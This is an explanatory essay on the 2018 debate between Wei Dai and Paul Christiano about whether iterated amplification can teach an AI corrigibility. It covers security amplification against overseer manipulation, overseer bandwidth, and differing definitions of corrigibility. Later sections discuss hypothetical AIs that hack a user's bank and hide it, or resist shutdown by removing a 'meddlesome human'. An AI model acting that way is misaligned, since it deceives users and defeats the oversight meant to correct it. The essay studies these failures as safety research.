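# Can corrigibility be learned safely? Wei Dai's question to Paul Christiano

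## How was iterated amplification supposed to keep an AI corrigible?

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI's disposition to help the people who oversee it stay informed, stay in control and correct its mistakes. By early April 2018, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018) had asked whether an AI could learn this disposition from people under Paul Christiano's training scheme, iterated amplification. Wei Dai could see no safe way for it to do so, and Christiano replied in the comments. Dai is a computer engineer known for the Crypto++ cryptographic library and for b-money, a 1998 design for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper cites. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center and has recently joined OpenAI's board, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

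Dai assumes readers know iterated amplification, the kind of agent it was meant to produce, and a later addition that was supposed to protect the human teachers from manipulation.

### The agent Christiano wanted

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, credited the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles. Much of the earlier discussion had dealt with narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. Christiano used the word as broadly as he could. He wanted AI systems that would help him to:

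- find out whether he had built the right AI, and correct any mistakes he had made
- stay informed about the AI's behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises
- make better decisions and get clearer about his own preferences
- acquire resources and remain in effective control of them
- make sure that his AI systems kept on doing all of this

The list, which ends with "and so on", describes a good assistant more than it defines a property. Christiano did not think anyone needed a formal definition before starting work.

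Christiano proposed to build such an assistant as what he called an act-based agent, which works from the short-term preferences of its overseer. The overseer is the person, alone or working with AI assistants, whose judgments train the agent. One of those preferences is that the agent be corrigible. So when the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need new evidence about its goals or carefully balanced incentives.

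Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost all agents with a fixed long-term goal will protect that goal from modification. Christiano thought act-based agents were generally an exception, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals, and the agent follows those too. He was more worried about an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and cooperates only as a means to them. If that agent has the values slightly wrong, it will stop cooperating and become the overseer's adversary.

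An act-based agent can also be wrong about its overseer. Christiano answered that even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that they want the robot to stop when they press the button and that they don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky had objected that this only looks easy to a human. Christiano disagreed, arguing that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the deception. But he limited the claim to situations like those in the agent's training, and left unfamiliar inputs to other techniques, chiefly adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the agent fail and training on them).

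"Short-term" can be misleading here because it covers what the overseer would want to happen next after thinking about it for a long time, which may well include steps in a long plan. The post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network proposes immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after an extensive search.

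Christiano also claimed that a sufficiently corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible over time. Even if that is true, a person has no useful preferences about the next action of a system whose actions they cannot understand, so the overseer has to become more capable along with the AI. Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), was the proposal for making that happen. Either idea could hold without the other, and *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats them as separate foundations of Christiano's programme.

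### One round of training

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the fullest technical account of the method a few months after the exchange, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and tried it on small problems. Their running example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. An AI that imitated a person's snap judgment would judge just as poorly, while one that learned from how transit systems actually turn out would have to wait ten years for each new data point.

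Call the person H and the current version of the AI X. A round then goes roughly like this:

1. H receives the question of which design is better and, instead of answering it, poses a smaller one: how do the total costs compare? A copy of X answers.
2. H puts further subquestions to other copies of X, for instance about how useful each design would be and what could go wrong with it.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, H weighs the replies and writes an overall answer. This is the amplification step, and H together with the copies forms a system that the paper writes as Amplifyᴴ(X).
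4. The developers train X on the original question paired with that final answer, so that it learns to give such answers directly, with no subquestions. This is distillation.
5. The improved X takes over as the assistant, and the process repeats.

At first X answers at random and gives H no help, so X can only learn answers that H could have given alone. Once X has learned those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns the harder answers too. The group does not have to be efficient, because one copy can still learn from ten that together do only 10% better. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers, and generates the training data in H's place. If all goes well, the result is a single model that approximates what an enormous team of copies of H would have said, without splitting questions.

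H, rather than an external score, sets the standard for a good answer by deciding what to ask and how to weigh the replies. For example, H decides how much disruption during construction a faster service is worth, or which risks are acceptable. Corrigibility was also supposed to come from these decisions. If H is honestly trying to help the user, and each copy of X behaves as H would, the hope is that the group is also trying to help the user, and that a model trained to reproduce the group's answers will do the same. The argument then repeats for the next round. Christiano conceded that a group's values might drift as it grew more capable, but he expected a group that was still corrigible to try to correct the drift.

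The experiments tested much less than this. Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks, with a short program standing in for the human. In one task, X had to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 63 times. The program split the problem in half. For 40 shuffles, it asked where the item would be after 20, then where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split up real problems. The results also show nothing about corrigibility, because the program standing in for the human has no disposition to help anyone.

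### Splitting questions as a defence

Up to this point, splitting exists to make X more capable. Christiano came to want it for safety as well.

Christiano pictured many copies of himself working together. One copy might, on one day in a million, feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large enough group can cope with that, because two copies are very unlikely to go wrong at once. But if a clever argument persuades one copy that he should sabotage the project, it will persuade the others too. Christiano used the word "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes a normally cooperative agent stop cooperating, which might also work through threats, trickery or some quirk of the interface. A model that imitates people inherits their weak points, and a model that searches hard for whatever people approve of is quite likely to find those weak points.

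Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. Christiano's candidate solution, meta-execution, answers a question without letting any single agent see anything as complex as the question. The procedure stores the question as a tree of messages, each a short piece of text with pointers to other messages. An agent sees only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer, ask a fresh agent a question, or reply to whoever asked.

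Suppose, as in one of his examples, that an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no agent needs to read it. One agent deals with "the sentence with this list of words", where each word is a pointer to a copy of the agent that has seen only that word and can answer questions about it. Other agents work out the meaning in steps, such as that somebody lacks a certain property and that the property is doing a certain activity. An attacker would then have to get the group to produce the phrase in its own internal messages. The agents make this difficult by wording those messages partly at random. Christiano thought this attack was probably quite a bit harder than showing an agent the phrase directly. He was much less sure that meta-execution could work at all, and in a later note he wrote that it cannot work on its own, though he still found the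 general approach plausible.

The case for expecting security to improve rests on an inequality. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual, and k⁰ the complexity of the foundational questions, the ones too simple to split any further. The hope is that

kᴬ > k⁰.

If so, the group can break down any input complex enough to contain an attack until every piece is below kᴬ, and therefore safe for the person who sees it. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Building a group out of such groups raises this minimum complexity again, and the step can be repeated until no attack remains at any complexity an attacker could reach.

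All of this needs a measure of complexity. Christiano's provisional one starts by imagining that someone asks him to pick a query at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or think of something that happened to him and ask about it. Half of the time, he supposes, he picks a random query and then picks one of the subqueries that would come up in answering it. Write µ(Q) for the probability that this process produces the query Q. Its complexity is

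k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A query is more complex if it would take more random draws to get it. With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability of drawing the query.

It is then possible to ask when a subquestion Q′ is simpler than the question Q it came from. The subquestion "when did [a] happen?" could come up in deciding whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, but also in deciding whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these routes adds to its probability. Suppose every question has 16 subquestions. The random process takes the subquestion route half of the time and then picks one of 16, so Q′ gets at least 1/(2 × 16), or 1/32, of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it:

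µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 32.

For Q′ to be simpler than Q, that combined probability has to be more than 32 times µ(Q). Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion must drop about 5 bits of information about the original, so a person who sees only the subquestion should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the full question. For example, if Q has a complexity of 40 bits and 64 questions of that complexity all lead to Q′, then Q′ has a complexity of 39 bits or less. Christiano thought the real situation would be somewhat better than this bound, since the random process has other ways of producing a simple question.

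The other side of the inequality is the complexity of the simplest attack on a person. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist, briefed on every problem anyone could think of. Someone who generates a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. If they are actively looking for attacks, he guessed, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On that basis, it looked feasible to check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random queries containing no attacks, fairly unsafe relying on the same for 10³⁰, and did not know where in between attacks would begin. On his scale, those figures are about 27 and 100 bits, a wide range for the number the whole argument depends on, and they are intuitions about a search he proposed rather than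 results from one.

Christiano was certain that the measure was not the right definition, and he expected a better one to come along. He suspected that a proper analysis would have to look at the whole network of questions and subquestions, and require that any small set of questions in it connect to many outside the set. He also granted that a group can behave incorrigibly even when every member is corrigible. To prevent that, the members would need more than good sense. They would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause it, and he thought that theory still had to be worked out.

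### What the overseer loses

Some things that people can do will not come apart into pieces, translation being the example that Dai had put to him. Christiano proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway and to accept the loss. What remains is what he called an "impoverished overseer", who in effect can respond only to the billion most common queries. (A billion is ten times the number he felt safe about, though both figures are loose.)

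Christiano could accept this if the impoverished overseer was still universal, meaning that enough copies of it, combined by repeated meta-execution, could reason as capably as one liked. Such a group would lack much of what ordinary people know, but it might make up for that by learning from the outside world, including human experts, and storing what it learned. He noted that using outside sources has its own risks, so the security problem would remain. He hoped this approach would at least separate that problem from training the agent.

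If the hope is right, the questions simpler than k⁰ form what Christiano called a core for reasoning. One could write down human answers to all of them in a giant lookup table and, by consulting it enough times, get arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Some core must exist if humans are universal, since one could take every question that a person can articulate in a lifetime. This doesn't show that there is a core small enough to be safe, and Christiano thought that finding one would take a better understanding of intelligence. He saw this as the most likely way for the more theoretical style of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, to prove useful. If amplification worked well, he thought the odds were about even that it would use an explicit core that people understood rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour.

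## Why did Wei Dai think corrigibility would be lost when tasks are split up?

Christiano had accepted that an overseer who sees only fragments would translate badly. Dai thought such an overseer would also be bad at being corrigible, and in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he used translation to explain why. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Skilled translators know far more than they can put into words, and they can use that knowledge only when they have a whole sentence and its context in front of them.
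2. Knowing how to help a user and keep that user in control is knowledge of the same kind.
3. An overseer who sees only small pieces of a task can't use most of this knowledge, and ends up taking everything literally.
4. An overseer who sees large pieces can use it, but a large piece may contain an attack, and the AI would then learn from a corrupted person.
5. The AI could try to learn what it lacks from other people later on, but it would have to show them either small pieces or large ones, and the same problem comes back.

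Dai concluded that an AI can't learn corrigibility safely, "at least not in a way that's clear to me". He had looked for a safe method without finding one, but in the comments he wrote that he was uncertain enough to want experiments.

### What a helpful person can't write down

Dai compared a translator's knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it learned from. A translator needs sentences in context, and someone trying to be corrigible needs a request that a person can understand, along with the user's background and current situation.

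Wei Dai arrived at the second premise by thinking about what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request as given against the user's morals and values, and above all keeps the user in control. He thought much of this process was hidden from introspection, including how he models a particular person and weighs one consideration against another.

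Amplification needs this knowledge when a person breaks a request into smaller tasks. If the group splits up that job as well, nobody in it sees the whole request. Dai pointed out that this could happen even without any fear of attacks, because the request and its context are too complex for one person to take in within the time allowed. The overseer would then misread requests without noticing, since someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous.

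A commenter, zhukeepa, added a real-life example of a socially awkward friend who read clever replies from slips of paper on dates. Telling the friend to stop is much easier than explaining what is wrong with it in a way that also prevents the next mistake of the same sort. Christiano accepted that such cases may show that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but he didn't think they showed that an AI has to share it to be safe.

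Dai also had two objections to Christiano's hope that the group could make up for its losses by learning from the outside world. If the early agents contribute only the ability to follow literal instructions, Dai couldn't see why they, rather than an ordinary machine learning system, should do this learning. He also objected that the AI would still have to decide how much to show the people it learned from.

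The dilemma depends on using size to judge whether an input is safe. When another commenter asked why size mattered most, Christiano replied that there are many possible reasons to trust an input, and that simplicity was just the one he had proposed relying on. Dai's fourth premise would be weaker if somebody found another reason to rely on.

### How little the overseer sees

William Saunders, who took part in the discussion, thought many readers had the wrong overseer in mind. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018), he distinguished two kinds. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to work on an input, reads as much of it as they can, and accepts any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer can look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether the input is the original question or a reply to a subquestion.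 They can pass anything else to other copies without looking at it.

Christiano's two figures, 10⁸ inputs as probably safe and 10³⁰ as probably unsafe, give a sense of how small these inputs would be. Saunders worked out what the range corresponds to:

| Kind of input | At 10⁸ | At 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
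| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English gets more words than arbitrary phrases do because it is predictable, so each word uses up less of the allowance.

Because the set is finite, a lookup table of the person's answers, like the one Christiano had imagined, could replace the person. Saunders concluded that if an amplified lookup table couldn't do a task, a low-bandwidth overseer couldn't do it either. He thought it was no longer accurate to say that the AI learns to reason from humans, because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

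This makes Dai's third premise much more convincing. It is fairly easy to imagine a sensible person with a free afternoon splitting up a request helpfully, but hard to imagine a table of answers to ten-word questions doing so. Saunders warned against combining evidence for different schemes. For example, someone might find amplification plausible with the sensible person in mind, then also count Christiano's confidence in it, which was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the approach but was still somewhat optimistic that further work would settle the matter.

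Dai thought the confusion came from an earlier version of Christiano's approach. Christiano had described the approach for some time before he added security amplification, the defence against attacks, in October 2016. In March 2016, Dai had summarised the basic agent as something like an uploaded human with one day to think, and Christiano hadn't objected. Even people who understood the new scheme might still have intuitions left over from the old one. Dai wished Christiano had written a post in big letters telling everyone to discard those intuitions.

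High-bandwidth oversight has the opposite weakness, since an attack that works on one copy of the overseer can spread to the rest. Saunders reported that Christiano thought it might be possible to leave the overseer insecure and use other techniques to make the final trained agent reliable in the worst case. If that worked, large pieces would no longer be so dangerous, which would remove one of the two problems in Dai's dilemma.

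Some researchers liked amplification but not its low-bandwidth version. In a 2019 exchange with Dai, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning it would probably produce a less capable AI than methods that ignore safety. He preferred to filter strange inputs instead. Dai asked whether anyone had written up this argument and whether Christiano agreed, since Christiano had last put the odds between the two kinds of overseer at about even.

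### Human transistors

Saunders suggested keeping low-bandwidth overseers corrigible by preparing them thoroughly beforehand, since the scheme limits what they see and how long they think only while they are working. AI safety researchers could train the overseers and write them a manual with a checklist for behaving corrigibly, including ways people can misread a task once it is split up. The researchers could also spend a long time attacking the overseers with hostile questions before letting them start. Saunders thought this preparation should be safe because it would happen with people in normal circumstances.

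On this view, the question should be whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could prepare someone to work with a group of assistants and spot an ambiguity in a request. It is unfair to ask whether someone with 15 minutes would spot it. Saunders agreed that such preparation seemed hard and might fail.

Dai answered that it would be as hard as writing an algorithm that models people and reliably detects the errors in its own model. The overseers have such abilities, but they can't use them on fragments and can't describe them well enough to put them in a manual. They would act as "human transistors", carrying out mechanical steps that somebody else had worked out and that a computer could run just as well.

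Christiano gave two reasons. He thought the more important one was that the algorithm might work but be hopelessly slow, in which case iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. The other was that even with very small inputs, a person can express much more than hand-written code can.

Dai replied that the first reason doesn't require a human. An algorithm could take the human's place from the start, and some other method of approximation might suit that algorithm better. Christiano was happy to accept a replacement that could compete with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward, but he didn't know of one. He also agreed with Dai that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped for a core that starts out poor at such things and improves as amplification proceeds. He thought working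 on the problem would be more useful than comparing intuitions about whether anyone could find a corrigible core without coding it by hand.

Christiano's side has some merit on the second reason. When Dai asked what the person would actually do all day, one of Christiano's examples was a request to list facts relating humans, age and the ocean. A possible answer is that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. Even this tiny question takes ordinary knowledge of the world that a transistor doesn't have, but it doesn't take knowledge of a particular user, which was the part Dai was worried about.

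### The undisciplined children

Dai posed a challenge in which the overseer is an expert translator and the group has to translate at least as well as the best machine translation software. The only method he could think of was for the overseer to imitate the software at the level of single artificial neurons, ignoring everything they knew about the two languages. Christiano thought something much simpler would probably work. The group could turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that into the target language, using richer representations as amplification went on.

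Dai asked to see this done and supplied a sentence whose subject was "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and which went on "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". He had picked it because it is subtly ambiguous. Christiano sketched the procedure as follows:

1. An agent receives the question of what a sentence means, with a pointer in place of the list of words.
2. It goes through every way of cutting the list in two. One of these cuts falls between "class" and "couldn't".
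3. For each cut, it asks other agents for the most plausible meanings of the first part and of the second part, and how plausible each meaning is.
4. It pairs up the meanings and asks what each pair would mean when joined together. Here, a noun phrase that refers to certain children joins a verb phrase that attributes something to them.
5. It compares the combined meanings. To do this, other agents consider what would follow if a meaning were true, how else the writer might have put it, and how likely anyone is to want to express it.

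The sentence has 20 words, so it can be cut in 19 places, and each part must then be cut too. Christiano noted that working through the entire tree would be exponentially slow. That is acceptable in principle, because nobody has to run the whole tree if a trained model can learn to approximate its answers.

The procedure fairly easily reaches the reading that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. Christiano took the other reading to be that the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. He admitted that the group would have to go a lot deeper to reach that one, and he wasn't sure it could without searching a very large database for the idiom or deliberately looking through similar meanings that the writer might have confused with the obvious one.

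A single quick sketch can't show that the method fails, and Christiano had found it very hard to get stuck when playing this sort of game. Still, he had difficulty reaching one reading, which is the sort of problem Dai had predicted. A fluent reader can notice the ambiguity without trying, but the group has to look for it, and will do so only if someone suspects it is there.

### When the detour is harder than the task

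Dai saw another problem in Christiano's answer. The group translates by applying linguistics, but machine learning at the time couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to match what it could learn from pairs of translated sentences. If this is common, the group may be able to do anything in principle while the model trained to imitate it stops improving partway. Language models can now translate and discuss grammar, so the example is dated, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

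Christiano agreed that, for iterated amplification as a whole, learning all of the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. He thought the problem would be mostly trivial without this restriction, because the group could do whatever research was needed to build an aligned AI and then hand over to it.

Dai offered a case that seemed to break the rule, the task of predicting some property of a molecule. A model can learn to do this from measurements. But an overseer who knows quantum mechanics would split the task into the steps of a simulation, which look much harder to learn than the prediction itself. An overseer who doesn't would have to split it into the steps of discovering quantum mechanics.

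Christiano answered that the group doesn't need quantum mechanics either. It should find whatever structure an ordinary learning system would use to make the prediction. Sometimes this will be a pattern that works for no visible reason, and then someone has to argue separately that using it is safe. Some trial and error is unavoidable. If you can see only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit with 20 gates, you eventually have to guess and check. This answers the objection about difficulty, but it loses part of the attraction of splitting tasks, which was that people would understand the reasoning.

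### Finding the mistake

Dai also asked how such a group would learn from its mistakes. If a customer sends back a batch of bad translations, gradient descent can adjust a neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to the error and changing all of them slightly. But the overseer's knowledge is fixed, and the error could have come from anywhere in an enormous tree of questions.

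Saunders first suggested running several versions of each question in parallel, with different approaches or random choices. Dai pointed out that this doesn't help if every version relies on the same mistaken idea, for instance because the whole field of linguistics is wrong about something. Saunders agreed and proposed tracing the error instead. One would find the agent that produced the wrong word, check which of its inputs was at fault, and then trace that input in the same way.

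Dai then imagined an ambiguous sentence that can be translated only by choosing one of its meanings. One large branch of the tree estimates how likely meaning A is, another does the same for meaning B, and the group picks the wrong one. Correcting the mistake requires working out which part of which branch to change. A programmer debugging translation software who speaks the language can see when an intermediate result makes no sense, but an agent that sees only fragments can't.

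Saunders thought the group might get by without this kind of judgment. It could start at the top, where the customer has supplied the right answer, ask how each reply would have to change to make the result more correct, and then do the same one level down. Each agent would need checking only once per pass, so a pass would take about as much work as producing the translation had. He conceded that several passes might be needed, and that the work of trying combinations of changes could grow exponentially.

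Christiano didn't expect to use anything like this. When something went wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience and trust whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than a reinforcement learning agent, rather than to correct them the way that agent does.

Dai wondered what that mechanism could be. If the overseer had never come across implicature, the linguists' term for what a speaker suggests without stating it, the group would have to invent the concept. A group that can do that can presumably do science in general. But then no example could count against the scheme, since one could always reply that the group would invent whatever tools it lacked. Christiano said that reinforcement learning agents don't rely on scientific research and that amplification should use the same mechanism they do. Dai objected that those agents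 find their mechanism by searching for whatever works, and Christiano had just called searching for trees that work "scary business", with all the normal problems of machine learning. Christiano replied that some searching was necessary but should be done carefully and kept to a minimum. He didn't explain how the search would find the right mechanism, which seems to me the weakest point in his side of the exchange.

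### Tests of splitting

Dai sent his post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research organisation running experiments on splitting up problems, hoping Ought would try something relevant. Ought was asking about the high-bandwidth case, such as whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if each member had 15 minutes and nobody knew the material. Saunders thought that if this failed, it would fail in the low-bandwidth case too, but if it worked, it would still be unclear whether each piece could be split further.

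Ought later ran experiments in which people judged arguments while seeing only part of the problem, and in 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. Both projects tested competence, and an accurate summary doesn't show whether the group that produced it would keep its user in control.

One commenter proposed a test of corrigibility to Ought. A malicious expert would recommend actions to an agent in a simulated environment, and some of these actions would be deceptive or designed to seize influence. A group whose members lacked the context would have to catch every such action. The reply was that the test would be interesting, but there were no plans to run it.

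## Did Dai and Christiano mean the same thing by "corrigible"?

In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai imagined asking an AI to make him some money. The AI hacks into his bank without leaving a trace, because it doesn't know that this goes against his morals. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility. He thought such failures would be hard to prevent once security amplification had removed most of what the overseer knows about people.

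Christiano didn't consider it incorrigible. He called it a failure of competence that a reasonably capable agent would probably avoid. He would have considered it incorrigible if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew its user would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back on its usual ways of asking for feedback and keeping people informed. In those cases the AI would have been working against correction, whereas the AI in Dai's example only lacked a piece of knowledge. Christiano thought people had a much better chance of preventing failures in which an AI actively works against correction.

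Dai and Christiano were arguing about different properties. Dai's corrigibility includes understanding the user well enough to help them and leave them in control. Christiano's requires the AI to try to do this to the best of its abilities. Splitting tasks into fragments clearly threatens Dai's version, because it takes away knowledge. It would threaten Christiano's only if it made the group stop trying, and Dai's translation analogy doesn't show that it would.

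### Intentions and consequences

Saunders had made a similar distinction before Dai brought up the bank. He used "intent corrigibility" to mean that a system never deliberately tries to produce bad outcomes, and "consequence corrigibility" to mean that it is competent at choosing actions whose results people would describe as corrigible. He thought iterated amplification had to guarantee intent corrigibility even in the worst case. The claim for consequence corrigibility was only that the system would perform well on average, as part of being generally competent, and he thought no reasoner with limited resources could guarantee more.

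On this view, Dai's dilemma becomes a trade-off between intent corrigibility and competence. Overseers who see a lot of information could produce a competent system that isn't intent corrigible, while overseers restricted to tiny inputs could produce one that is intent corrigible but too incompetent to keep its user in control. Saunders didn't know whether any amount of information in between would make a system good enough in both respects.

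However, he disagreed with Christiano about the bank case and classed it as a failure of intent corrigibility. As he saw it, the AI had built an approximate model of its user's morals and optimised it too hard, producing a plan that scored well on the model but badly on the user's actual morals. The AI could have avoided this with little knowledge of the particular user if it had known that optimising an approximation can go wrong. It could also have asked a question or imitated what a person would do. His example of a consequence failure was a user who is fine with hacking the bank as long as he stays out of jail. The AI underestimates the police, and the user is arrested and loses control of his situation.

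Dai didn't specify how the AI came up with its plan, so Saunders and Christiano may have been judging different AIs. The AI made the mistake Saunders described if it searched thousands of plans for the highest score, and the one Christiano described if it just didn't know that the user minded hacking.

Another example in the discussion separates the two causes more clearly. An AI scores actions by adding up many features that humans can interpret, and it picks "punch the human". It could have picked this because many of the weights are slightly wrong, or because a single feature, "this action prevents the human from turning me off", has a high weight. The hope was to rule out the second cause, even if nobody could rule out the first.

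### How a search can come to favour hiding

Christiano called the second kind of cause incorrigible optimisation, a search for good outcomes that favours a plan because the plan escapes the user's correction. It can come from splitting up a question in a way that looks harmless. An overseer asked what to do might first ask what the user values, call the answer V, and then ask, "What behavior is best according to values V?"

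Suppose V is slightly wrong and scores the bank hack 10, while the best plan the user would accept scores 6. If the AI reports the hack, the user stops it and the AI gets 6. If it keeps quiet, it gets 10. An AI that searches for the highest score will therefore keep quiet, even though nobody designed it to want to deceive. Saunders pointed out that this can happen when the second step uses a better model of the user than the first. The AI can then predict the user's objection, but it treats the objection as an obstacle when it should treat it as evidence that V is wrong.

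Dai wondered whether the question would be acceptable with equally good models in both steps, or with only mild optimisation. Christiano thought it would never be robustly corrigible and was "just not a good question to be asking". He thought the overseer should instead ask what to do given that V is the best guess about the user's values. An agent answering that question has a reason to find out more before it acts, because V might be wrong, and it will treat an objection from the user as useful information.

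Dai had misread this too, assuming that V would already include uncertainty about the user's values because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. Since both he and Saunders were confused, he guessed that more than 80% of readers were as well. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough, because the agent also has to represent the fact that V is supposed to be the *user's* values. The agent can reason backwards from V to a plan, but if one step is to make sure "this meddlesome human" can't stop it, the agent should notice that the step is bad.

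The same applies to small tasks. If the user wants toast, Christiano would have the group ask for the fastest way to make it corrigibly, not just the fastest way, or work out the pros and cons of a method while devising it. This probably takes a larger tree of questions to reach the same performance, though he hoped it would add little overhead to the trained model. He thought it looked doable but wasn't sure, and he said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

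Spotting the meddlesome-human step takes no knowledge of a particular user, so Christiano's corrigibility is much easier to preserve than Dai's when the work is split into fragments. But real plans are rarely so explicit. One commenter worried that early in amplification, when no member of the group has the context and the group isn't yet very capable, it could be fooled by many deceptive actions that people would recognise intuitively. The reply was that something must have led the system to rate such an action highly, for example a simulation in which punching the human gave it control of the reward button, and that the group might be able to find that cause or forbid such simulations. This was only a hope, and it brings back a version of Dai's problem, since somebody has to recognise the cause while seeing only part of it.

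### Where Dai's objection applied

Christiano described his goal as a plan in three steps:

1. Reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour.
2. Work out whether, and in what sense, this creates a "basin of attraction" towards desirable outcomes, meaning a range of starting points from which the AI and its users would move towards them.
3. Make the AI competent enough to be inside that basin.

Christiano thought Dai's concerns applied to the first and third steps, but mostly to the third. In his view, a bank hack was nowhere near severe enough to knock an AI out of the basin of corrigibility. The core of reasoning he hoped for had to avoid incorrigible optimisation from the start, but it could get better at modelling users later.

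Dai then wrote that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant. In his defence, he said that some items on Christiano's original list of what a corrigible AI helps with seemed to require something close to a human's ability to model people. Dai offered to correct his post and asked Christiano to complete the sentence "It actually means ___."

Christiano said that by "corrigible" he had meant helping to the best of the AI's abilities, with no particular level of helpfulness at which an AI becomes corrigible, but that even this wasn't exactly right. He called Dai's post a reasonable response to his public writing, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current best guess about how amplification could work. Dai settled for a note at the top of the post saying that he wasn't using the word quite as Christiano did. He also told Christiano that, among the people he had discussed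 things with at length online, Christiano tended to be the hardest to understand when writing about alignment.

### Well-meaning and incompetent

Part of Dai's objection still applies under Christiano's definition. Suppose an AI is corrigible in Christiano's sense but much worse than a typical person at modelling its user. Dai argued that it will either refuse every task that requires such modelling or make far more mistakes than a human assistant would. It might eventually learn to model people, but if it starts from a "brain" very unlike a human one, learning this could require superhuman speed or intelligence. An AI at roughly human level would then still be unsafe or of little use.

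Christiano didn't accept that such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, because modelling the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He also expected a human-level AI's understanding of people to depend mainly on its capacity and what it had practised, and much less on the early stages of amplification. Current language models are fairly good at working out what people mean, which supports his view in general. But they learned this from enormous amounts of ordinary human text, so they are weak evidence about an AI trained by overseers who see ten words at a time.

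Dai also worried that the group would have to improvise a way of learning the user's values, without the assumptions about people that humans inherit or pick up over a lifetime. Christiano replied that one could list thousands of abilities that might fail to carry over, such as negotiating treaties, making laws or anticipating problems five years ahead. He was aiming for an AI that could discuss such risks coherently with people and act sensibly given its own limits. Dai answered that an AI has to be fairly good at philosophy to know where its limits are.

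Alex Zhu, who posted as zhukeepa, tried to identify the missing ability more precisely. Let A be a person with values V, and S an AI that assists them. S is "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever A would consider an action high-impact with respect to V, S classifies it as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. He argued as follows:

1. An AI without this ability can make catastrophic errors.
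2. Corrigibility depends on it, because high-impact actions are the ones the AI must check with A.
3. S learns to recognise them from examples, so it has to generalise correctly to situations unlike those examples.
4. To do that, it needs the concepts that A thinks with.
5. It can't learn those concepts unless it knows how to pursue V in the way A does.
6. If S's "brain" starts out very different from A's, it can't model A's concepts unless it is much smarter than A.

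Zhu thought an AI that much smarter would be untrustworthy. The argument matters most when mistakes are hard to undo. If an AI assistant misunderstands what users like, the programmer can go back to an earlier version of the code. But a founder who hands the company to a chief executive with the wrong instincts may not get it back.

Christiano disagreed with steps 2, 4 and 5 and with the conclusion. He thought an AI that overlooks the moral importance of a decision may destroy a lot of value, but isn't behaving incorrigibly. He also thought sharing A's concepts was only one way to generalise well. Zhu then clarified that he meant an AI without this ability would be unsafe even if it was corrigible.

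Christiano thought catastrophic errors by a well-meaning AI were "quite rare" and a much smaller problem than AIs that aren't trying to help. He argued that an AI may need great sophistication to decide which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that an agreement restricting all of its future behaviour is a big deal. It seemed to him that Zhu was imagining an AI that was brilliant in some ways and implausibly stupid in others.

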